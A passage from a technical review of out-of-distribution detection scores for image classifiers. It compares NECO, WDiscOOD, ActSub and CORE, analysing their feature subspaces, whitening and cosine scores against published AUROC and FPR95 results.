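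The paper also reports results for NuSA, whose average was within 0.6 points of NECO's on both ResNet-18 tests. This would fit the idea that the two subspaces nearly coincide under neural collapse, but the NuSA figures are doubtful because the paper also gives NuSA an average AUROC of 90.92% on the ImageNet ViT-B/16. The original NuSA score cannot rank images on that model if its last layer has full rank.

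### The trouble with DeiT

DeiT is a vision transformer that Ben Ammar and colleagues describe as trained by distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The NECO ratio alone did poorly on it, with an AUROC between 55% and 60% on four of the five OOD sets. Multiplying by the maximum logit raised its average AUROC to 77.44%, still below maximum softmax probability (79.05%) and the Mahalanobis score (81.57%). However, NECO had the lowest average FPR95, at 63.90%.

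Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that distillation may have hindered neural collapse. Another possible cause of the ratio's poor result on DeiT is the division by the feature norm. Without that division, the residual norm had an AUROC of 77.18%, 17 points higher than the ratio. If there were no small subspace for the OOD features to depart from, the residual norm should have failed too.

One explanation is that OOD features are not shorter than ID features in DeiT, so dividing by the length would remove useful evidence instead of irrelevant variation. We can't tell from this comparison, because the two scores also use different origins and subspace dimensions. The effect varied across the other networks, where going from the residual norm to the ratio gained 4.8 points on SwinV2 and 0.7 on ViT-B/16, but lost 1.6 on ResNet-50.

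A user cannot easily tell in advance whether division will help. That depends on how the lengths of ID features compare with those of OOD features, and only the ID lengths are easy to measure beforehand.

### Later tests

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included NECO among the 22 scores they tested on CIFAR-sized images. On VGG-13, it was among the scores that appeared most often in the best groups for at least one training method, though less consistently than the energy score. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores they name include ViM and the residual and reconstruction errors, but not NECO. One would expect the reverse from the original paper, where NECO had the best averages on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

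The two papers also differ on which networks collapse more. Ben Ammar and colleagues found stronger collapse in their vision transformer than in their ResNet-18, and used this to explain NECO's better results there. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found weaker collapse in vision transformers than in VGG-13 on all four ID datasets. Their measure of variation within classes relative to differences between classes was 0.012 to 0.037 for the transformers and 0.002 to 0.010 for VGG-13. Both findings may be correct, since the convolutional networks and training procedures differ, but together they don't support a general rule that vision transformers collapse more.

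They also disagree about pretraining. Ben Ammar and colleagues think it brings on collapse sooner and so helps to separate OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest it may make those images harder to separate. A network pretrained on many classes has already learned directions for objects missing from the fine-tuning data, so an image of such an object may fall inside an existing subspace instead of outside it. For example, a network that learned foxes and wolves in pretraining may put them close to dogs after fine-tuning on a dataset where dogs are the only similar class. Neither paper tests its explanation by varying the pretraining classes.

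The same comparison covers reconstruction error from ordinary and kernel principal component analysis, but not the product of that error and the log-sum-exp of the logits. On the transformers, the kernel error was in the best group for middle-distance images on three of the four ID datasets. This supports reconstruction error as a detector for such networks, but doesn't show whether multiplying it by the log-sum-exp, as Guan and colleagues do, would improve it there.

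## Other subspaces, and the direction of the residual

Most of the scores so far split a feature by how much the training features vary in each direction. Three later scores also combine two sources of evidence but split the feature differently. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) splits it by how well each direction separates the training classes. ActSub (Zöngür and colleagues) splits it by how strongly each direction affects the logits. CORE (Yang and colleagues) removes only the component along the predicted class's weight vector. ActSub and CORE use the direction of the remainder instead of its length.

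| Score | Directions set aside | Measure of the remainder | Other evidence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Highest variance | Length | Energy | Difference |
| WDiscOOD | Best separation of class means | Whitened distance from the training mean | Distance to the nearest class mean | Weighted sum |
| ActSub | Strongest effect on the logits | Cosine similarity to training features | Energy after activation shaping | Product with an exponent |
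| CORE | Predicted class's weight vector | Cosine with a class direction | Energy | Standardised sum |

### Class information without logits

ViM takes its class information from the logits, so it needs a trained last layer. WDiscOOD takes it from labelled training features through linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions v that maximise

J(v) = vᵀBv / vᵀΣ_Wv

B measures the spread of the class means around the overall mean, and Σ_W is the within-class covariance. J is high for directions along which the classes are far apart and each class is compact. The method has five steps.

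1. Whiten each feature by computing y = Σ_W^(−1/2) x.
2. Find the directions with the highest J among the whitened features. Chen and colleagues keep 1,000 for ResNet-50 and 500 for ViT-B/16.
3. Project y onto these directions and measure the distance a to the nearest class mean.
4. Take the rest of y and measure its distance b from the mean of all training features.
5. Use a + αb as the OOD score, with α = 5 for ResNet-50 and α = 1 for ViT-B/16.

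Whitening rescales the features so that the average variance within a class is the same in every direction. Suppose familiar images typically differ from their class mean by 2 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A deviation of 2 in the first direction is ordinary, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second is five times the usual size. Judged by plain length, the first deviation is stranger, but after whitening the two have lengths of 1 and 5. *MaRS* applies the same division by variance within the residual space and reports that it works better than the plain residual norm.

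On ResNet-50, leaving out the whitening lowers WDiscOOD's average AUROC from 87.23% to 81.17% and raises its FPR95 from 49.86% to 74.56%. Whitening only after the split brings AUROC back to 86.20%. This recovers five of the six lost points, though Chen and colleagues call it a slight improvement. Most of the benefit on this network therefore comes from measuring distances in units of normal variation rather than from finding better discriminative directions. On ViT-B/16, whitening before the split adds only 0.9 points.

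### A reweighted Mahalanobis distance

For ResNet-50, WDiscOOD is closely related to the Mahalanobis score. The 1,000 ImageNet class means span at most 999 directions around their overall mean, so 1,000 discriminative directions capture every difference between them. In the remaining 1,048 directions all the class means coincide, and b is the distance to each of them at once. If the discriminative directions are perpendicular unit vectors, Pythagoras' theorem gives

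Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean = √(a² + b²)

WDiscOOD combines the same two distances as a + 5b.

WDiscOOD gives b five times the weight of a, and this factor does not correct a difference in scale. For normally distributed whitened features, a distance in k dimensions averages about √k and has a standard deviation of about 0.7, unless k is very small. Here a and b would both be about 32 and vary by about the same amount, so the Mahalanobis distance would weigh them almost equally. Real features are not exactly normal, but this suggests that WDiscOOD is a Mahalanobis distance with extra weight on the residual. The relation is looser for ViT-B/16, because 500 directions leave some differences between class means in the remainder.

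Chen and colleagues tested eight values of α between 0.01 and 100 on ResNet-50. Over a wide range of α, the combined score had a higher average AUROC on the OOD sets than either of its parts, but they give no rule for choosing α from ID images alone.

The table gives averages over Textures, SUN, Places, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, in percent.

| Score | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ViT-B/16 AUROC | ViT-B/16 FPR95 |
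|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.84 | 96.30 | 94.11 | 27.56 |
| ViM's residual alone | 84.01 | 56.72 | 92.44 | 34.59 |
| ViM | 84.91 | 53.70 | 94.25 | 27.53 |
| WDiscOOD's remainder alone | 86.56 | 53.74 | 93.72 | 30.35 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.64 | 53.20 | 94.27 | 27.22 |
| WDiscOOD | 87.23 | 49.85 | 94.44 | 26.38 |

WDiscOOD's remainder beats ViM's residual by 2.6 points of AUROC on ResNet-50 and 1.3 on ViT-B/16. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence for their choice of subspace, but their remainder is also whitened and ViM's is not. On ViT-B/16 they also scale each feature to length one before fitting, so the comparison changes two things on ResNet-50 and three on ViT-B/16.

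Adding the distance to the nearest class mean lowers FPR95 by about 4 points on both networks. That distance does better than the remainder on SUN, Places and iNaturalist, but worse on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. The energy score and ViM's residual split the datasets similarly, except for OpenImage-O, where each has sometimes done better.

The ResNet-50 results are weak evidence about whether class information should come from logits. The energy score is no better than guessing on this network, as it was on the ResNet-50 in the NECO paper, so it could add almost nothing to ViM. ViT-B/16 is the fairer test, and there the AUROCs of Energy, ViM, Mahalanobis and WDiscOOD are all within 0.4 points of each other. Distances to class means can apparently replace the logits on this network without lowering AUROC, but they improve it only slightly. Chen and colleagues did not add the energy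 score to their own remainder, which would have shown whether the logits still improve detection.

WDiscOOD doesn't use logits, so it also works with image encoders that have no classification layer. Chen and colleagues tested it on two such encoders, both ResNet-50s. With supervised contrastive training, which pulls features of the same class together, WDiscOOD had an average AUROC of 90.89%, compared with 90.35% for a nearest-neighbour score and 89.78% for Mahalanobis. With CLIP's image encoder, the averages were 75.74%, 67.22% and 75.31%, respectively. Unlike ViM, WDiscOOD needs class labels for the images used to fit it.

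### Splitting a feature by its effect on the logits

ActSub defines its subspaces using only the last layer's weights, W. It takes the N perpendicular directions from W's singular value decomposition. The singular value σ_i is the size of the change in the logits per unit of movement along direction i. Zöngür and colleagues call the k directions with the largest singular values "decisive" and the rest "insignificant".

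In ResNet-50, the insignificant directions include the null space that NuSA uses and directions with small but nonzero singular values. ActSub therefore also works on ViT-B/16, where NuSA cannot rank images if W has full rank.

A proof in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) helps to show how little these directions can affect the energy score. The log-sum-exp never changes by more than the length of the change in the logits. A feature that moves a distance t within the insignificant directions therefore changes its log-sum-exp by at most

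σ_{k+1} × t

where σ_{k+1} is the largest singular value among them. No other choice of N − k directions has a smaller worst-case effect on the logits.

Zöngür and colleagues choose the k that makes the average lengths of the two parts as close to equal as possible over the training images. When a feature's two parts are equal in length, each is about 71% as long as the full feature. This rule needs no labels or OOD images. In tests on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, moving away from equal lengths in either direction made OOD detection worse, and the decisive part's classification accuracy was already close to its best at equal lengths.

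ActSub scores the insignificant part by its direction. It computes the cosine between this part of the new feature and the same part of each feature in a random 10% of the training set, then averages the highest cosines to get c. The first score is

A = −ln(1 − c)

An average cosine of 0.9 gives A = 2.3, and 0.99 gives 4.6. The logarithm spreads out cosines close to 1, which would otherwise fall in a narrow range.

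The second score, E, is the log-sum-exp of logits computed from the decisive part alone. ActSub first applies an activation-shaping method to this part, usually SCALE, which rescales features exponentially. Such methods select or rescale feature entries by size. The insignificant component can change which entries are largest without changing the logits much, so ActSub removes it before shaping.

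The final score, which is higher for familiar images, is

A^λ × E

Taking logarithms gives λ ln A + ln E, so λ is the weight on ln A. The main ImageNet results use λ = 2 for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for MobileNetV2, and the ViT-B/16 test with SCALE uses 1. Zöngür and colleagues tuned λ on OOD validation images, such as those in NINCO for the main ImageNet tests, so ActSub does not meet the stricter definition of a post-hoc score that Krumpl and colleagues use.

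Zöngür and colleagues expect the insignificant part to help because the training loss barely acts on it. They say the network keeps much of its random initial behaviour there, and that random features can help tell inputs apart. This is only partly right. The loss gradient at the feature is W times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so it has no component in the current null space. But W changes during training, and updates to earlier layers affect the whole feature. Training can therefore reshape the features even in directions that end up in the null space.

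### Low variance is different from low influence

ViM and ActSub would find nearly the same subspaces if features varied least in the directions that affect the logits least. Zöngür and colleagues give evidence against this condition from ResNet-50, using the direction that raises every logit equally, (Wᵀ)⁺1, where 1 is a vector of ones.

This direction aligned almost perfectly with the one that has the smallest nonzero singular value, so it has very little influence on the logits. Weight decay could explain this. Kunin and colleagues showed that the sum of the class weights can shrink without raising the training loss, and a smaller sum reduces this direction's effect on the logits. But the direction also aligned with many high-variance principal directions, most strongly with the highest-variance one. ActSub therefore counts it as insignificant, while much of it falls inside ViM's principal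 subspace.

One direction in one network can show that the two orderings differ, but not how much the difference matters for detection. Zöngür and colleagues measured detection with ActSub using four ways of splitting the feature. The table gives AUROC, in percent, for ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD near sets (NINCO and SSB-hard) and far sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).

| Split | Cosine part, near | Cosine part, far | Full score, near | Full score, far |
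|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, 512 kept | 64.10 | 71.55 | 80.40 | 96.17 |
| The same, with variance along (Wᵀ)⁺1 set to zero | 65.68 | 90.62 | 80.69 | 96.73 |
| Null space of the last layer | 66.43 | 92.20 | 80.04 | 96.78 |
| Singular values | 67.51 | 92.74 | 84.24 | 96.96 |

The second row differs from the first only in forcing one direction into the remainder, yet the cosine part gains 19 points on far OOD images. Zöngür and colleagues interpret this as support for separating variance from influence. The gain is strong evidence that the choice of basis matters, but the added direction, (Wᵀ)⁺1, may not be the cause. The null space does even better without containing that direction, since moving along it changes the logits. Setting the variance along it to zero also changes the other principal directions, which could explain part of the gain.

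With the full score, the four splits differ by only 0.8 points on far OOD images, but the singular value split leads by at least 3.5 points on near OOD images.

### Near and far images favour different parts

The next table shows where ActSub's gains come from on the same ResNet-50 and the same near and far sets.

| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE on the whole feature | 81.36 | 59.76 | 96.53 | 16.53 |
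| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.90 | 56.39 | 93.58 | 29.31 |
| Cosine in the insignificant part | 67.51 | 76.27 | 92.74 | 29.51 |
| ActSub | 84.24 | 52.60 | 96.96 | 14.29 |

The near-OOD gain in AUROC comes entirely from removing the insignificant part before applying SCALE. Adding the cosine score afterwards lowers near-OOD AUROC by 0.7 points but improves FPR95 by 3.8. On far-OOD images, removing the insignificant part lowers AUROC by 3 points, and adding the cosine score then brings ActSub to 0.4 points above SCALE. Much of the residual's contribution on far-OOD images is therefore to offset the loss caused by the split.

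Most of that improvement comes from Textures. In Zöngür and colleagues' main ResNet-50 test, adding the cosine score to the decisive part raised AUROC from 89.09% to 97.66% on Textures, but slightly lowered it on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. With MobileNetV2, the cosine score alone averaged only 76.20% AUROC, and adding it also helped only on Textures.

Activation shaping works badly on ViT-B/16. SCALE alone had a near-OOD AUROC of 59.03%, which ActSub raised to 77.12%. Zöngür and colleagues therefore also tried ActSub with GEN, a score based on the softmax probabilities, in place of SCALE. This version did better than ViM on near-OOD images (78.45% vs. 77.03%) but worse on far-OOD images (91.62% vs. 92.84%).

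ActSub does not need to store all the features in its 10% sample. Replacing them with cluster centres, equal in number to 0.1% of the training set, lowered near-OOD AUROC from 84.24% to 83.73% and far-OOD AUROC from 96.96% to 96.85%.

### Removing one weight vector

CORE sets aside much less of the feature. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, it splits the feature x into

x_∥ = (xᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

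x_⊥ = x − x_∥

The first component lies along w, and the remainder x_⊥ is perpendicular to w. For ResNet-50, the remainder spans 2,047 of the 2,048 dimensions, compared with 1,048 for ViM's residual. The remainder still contains most of what separates the other classes.

To fit CORE, Yang and colleagues compute this remainder for some training images of each class, average the remainders within each class, and scale each average to length one. The result, m_c, is the typical direction of the remainder for class c. For a new image with predicted class ŷ, the direction score is the cosine between x_⊥ and m_ŷ. CORE standardises this cosine and the log-sum-exp using ID training images, then adds them. A high sum suggests that the image is ID.

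Fitting CORE on the full ImageNet training set, instead of the 1% sample also used for ViM, raised average AUROC by at most 0.8 points. Estimating one average direction per class requires far less data than estimating a covariance matrix. For ResNet-50, the directions occupy about 8 megabytes, roughly the same as ViM's matrix R. The score adds only two inner products and a few simpler operations per image.

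Averaged over five networks with eight OOD sets each, AUROC was 80.6% for energy alone, 81.3% for direction alone and 84.9% for CORE. CORE beat Energy in 33 of the 40 combinations of network and OOD set and tied in one, while ViM beat Energy in 23. Five of CORE's six losses were on near-OOD sets: SSB-hard on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 on both CIFAR-100 networks, and Tiny ImageNet on the ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the direction score weakens when OOD images come from classes very similar to the ID classes, because the remainders of these images point the same way as those of ID images.

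AUROC and FPR95 again gave different rankings on ViT-B/16, where CORE's AUROC was 5.0 points higher than Energy's but its FPR95 was slightly worse (61.8% against 60.7%). On Swin-B, CORE improved both measures, and FPR95 fell from 44.8% to 37.2%.

### How class-specific the direction is

Yang and colleagues interpret m_c as a signature of class c, but some of it may be common to all classes because CORE does not subtract the overall mean from the features. Suppose two classes have mean features (3, 0, 10) and (−3, 0, 10) and weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Removing each mean's component along its class's weight vector leaves (0, 0, 10) for both. The two class directions are therefore identical and point toward the overall mean.

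Such a direction can still be useful for detection. An OOD feature at (3, 8, 10) has a remainder of (0, 8, 10), whose cosine with the shared direction is 0.78, compared with 1 for either class mean. But the score would then measure departure from the training set as a whole, as ViM's residual does. Networks with ReLU features, which cannot be negative, are the most likely to have a large shared component. Testing a version of CORE with one direction for all classes would show how much the class-specific part adds. Yang and colleagues' ablations vary the logit score, the standardisation, the weights and the combination rule, but do not include this version.

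The reported mean cosine is higher for ID images than for OOD images on all five networks. The difference is 0.05 to 0.09 on the convolutional networks, 0.27 on ViT-B/16 and 0.33 on Swin-B. A larger difference in means does not always give better detection, because the spread of the scores matters too. ResNet-50 has a difference of only 0.09, but its direction score has an AUROC of 84.3%, compared with 82.3% for ViT-B/16.

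### Perpendicular components and independent evidence

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE is robust because x_∥ and x_⊥ are perpendicular. In their account, energy comes from x_∥ and the direction score from x_⊥, so the failures of the two scores are approximately independent.

The energy score, however, also depends on x_⊥. Take two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and no bias. The feature (5, 0) has logits of 5 and 3 and a log-sum-exp of 5.13. The feature (5, 2) has the same x_∥ and the same first logit, but its x_⊥ raises the second logit to 4.6, which raises the log-sum-exp to 5.51.

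Yang and colleagues acknowledge this effect and suggest that neural collapse limits it, but that seems untrue for most logits. With 1,000 fully collapsed classes, the class weight vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so the other 999 logits depend almost entirely on x_⊥.

The effect on the energy score can still be small, because the gradient of the log-sum-exp is the sum of the class weight vectors, each multiplied by its softmax probability. A small change in x_⊥ therefore affects the log-sum-exp only through the terms for the other classes. Their probabilities add up to 0.01 if the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99, and to 0.6 if it gives 0.4. The two scores are thus nearly separate when the prediction is confident, but a change in x_⊥ can affect both when it is uncertain.

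An ablation by Yang and colleagues suggests that this entanglement has little effect on the results. Without a bias, the maximum logit is exactly wᵀx_∥, so it does not change with x_⊥ as long as the predicted class stays the same. Replacing energy with the maximum logit lowered CORE's average AUROC only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

Completely separating the two inputs would still not make the scores statistically independent. If every feature had the form (t, t), its coordinates would lie along perpendicular axes, but each would determine the other. In a classifier, an image that shows objects from two classes could have a smaller component along the predicted class's weights and a remainder that points toward the other class, which would make both scores unusual for the same reason.

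Independence therefore has to be measured. Yang and colleagues report correlations of 0.30 for ResNet-18 with SVHN and 0.40 for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O, and call the failures approximately independent. The paper's supplement gives correlations from 0.05 to 0.49 across all five networks, measured separately on ID and OOD images.

The two sets of figures differ, perhaps because the first mixes ID and OOD images. If two scores each separate the groups with an AUROC of 83%, pooling equal numbers of ID and OOD images gives a correlation of about 0.3 even when the scores are uncorrelated within each group. Correlations within each group better indicate whether the scores contain the same information.

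The table sets these correlations beside the results. The last column extends the earlier model of two normal scores to allow for correlation. If z_1 and z_2 are the standard normal values that correspond to the two AUROCs, and ρ_ID and ρ_OOD are the correlations, the standardised sum should have

AUROC = Φ((z_1 + z_2) / √(2 + ρ_ID + ρ_OOD))

| Network | Correlation, ID and OOD | Energy | Direction | CORE | Gain over the better part | Model |
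|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.08, 0.07 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 1.8 | 85.3 |
| WideResNet | 0.49, 0.30 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 3.6 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32, 0.15 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 | 88.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.07, 0.10 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 2.0 | 88.2 |
| Swin-B | 0.06, 0.05 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 2.5 | 93.3 |

The WideResNet has both the highest correlation and the largest gain, whereas the gains should be largest where the correlation is lowest if independence explained them. On the three networks with correlations of 0.10 or less, CORE falls 2.6 to 3.9 points short of the model's predictions. These predictions are rough, because they use averages over very different OOD sets and assume normal scores with equal spreads. Correlation also measures only linear relationships. A more direct test would count how many of the OOD images missed by energy are also missed by the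 direction score.

CORE beats both of its component scores on all five networks. This supports the more modest claim that the two scores complement each other, but it does not show that perpendicularity is the cause.

### A sum does not flag every unusual score

Yang and colleagues also describe the sum as an "OR" rule, which flags an image if either score is anomalous, but in a sum a high value in one score can offset a low value in the other. For example, an image whose log-sum-exp is 3 standard deviations below the ID average and whose direction score is 2 above has a sum of −1, the same as an unremarkable image that is 0.5 below average on both.

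Since high values suggest ID, the minimum of the two scores, which is low whenever either score is low, would come closer to an OR rule than the maximum, which is low only when both are.

In the paper's ablation, a smoothed minimum had an average AUROC of 83.8%, between those of the sum and the maximum. The sum was better on all five networks, so moving closer to a true OR rule made detection worse. We would expect this if many OOD images are slightly unusual on both scores, since a sum can combine two weak signals while a minimum uses only the lower score. Because CORE uses the sum, it can accept an image with a very abnormal direction if its logits are high enough, just as ViM can accept one with a large residual.

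### Length against direction

Zöngür and colleagues report a version of ActSub that uses the ordinary energy score, with no activation shaping. This version is closer to ViM than the full method is. They tested both on a released ResNet-50, and the table gives AUROC in percent.

| OOD set | Energy | ViM | Cosine score alone | Energy times cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 87.42 | 91.77 | 95.21 |
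| SUN | 85.89 | 81.07 | 87.43 | 91.20 |
| Places | 82.86 | 78.40 | 82.08 | 87.63 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 96.83 | 98.33 | 97.43 |
| Average | 86.17 | 85.93 | 89.90 | 92.87 |

As in the earlier ResNet-50 tests, adding ViM's residual norm to the energy score helps only on Textures. Multiplying the energy score by the cosine score helps on all four datasets, by 6.7 points on average. The product also beats the cosine score alone on every dataset except Textures, where it is slightly worse.

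One likely reason is that a cosine does not depend on the feature's length. It therefore avoids the problem that Guan and colleagues found with long familiar features, without a separate step to divide by length.

But the comparison does not isolate direction, because it also changes the subspace and replaces a single number with a search through training features. The version of ActSub that uses principal components is a fairer test, since its remainder is the same type as ViM's. The cosine score in that version had an AUROC of only 71.55% on far OOD images. Adding it to the shaped energy score changed far AUROC from 96.10% to 96.17% and lowered near AUROC from 80.97% to 80.40%. Direction therefore helped little in a low-variance remainder, although it worked well in a low-influence one.

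Small residuals may be part of the problem. Suppose two familiar images have residuals of (0.01, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.01). Both residuals are tiny, so ViM correctly treats the images as ordinary. But the cosine between the residuals is −0.8, so a score based on direction treats them as almost opposite. The residual left by principal component analysis lies in the directions with the least variation, where such noise matters most. CORE rarely has this problem, because removing one direction out of hundreds or thousands usually leaves a large residual.
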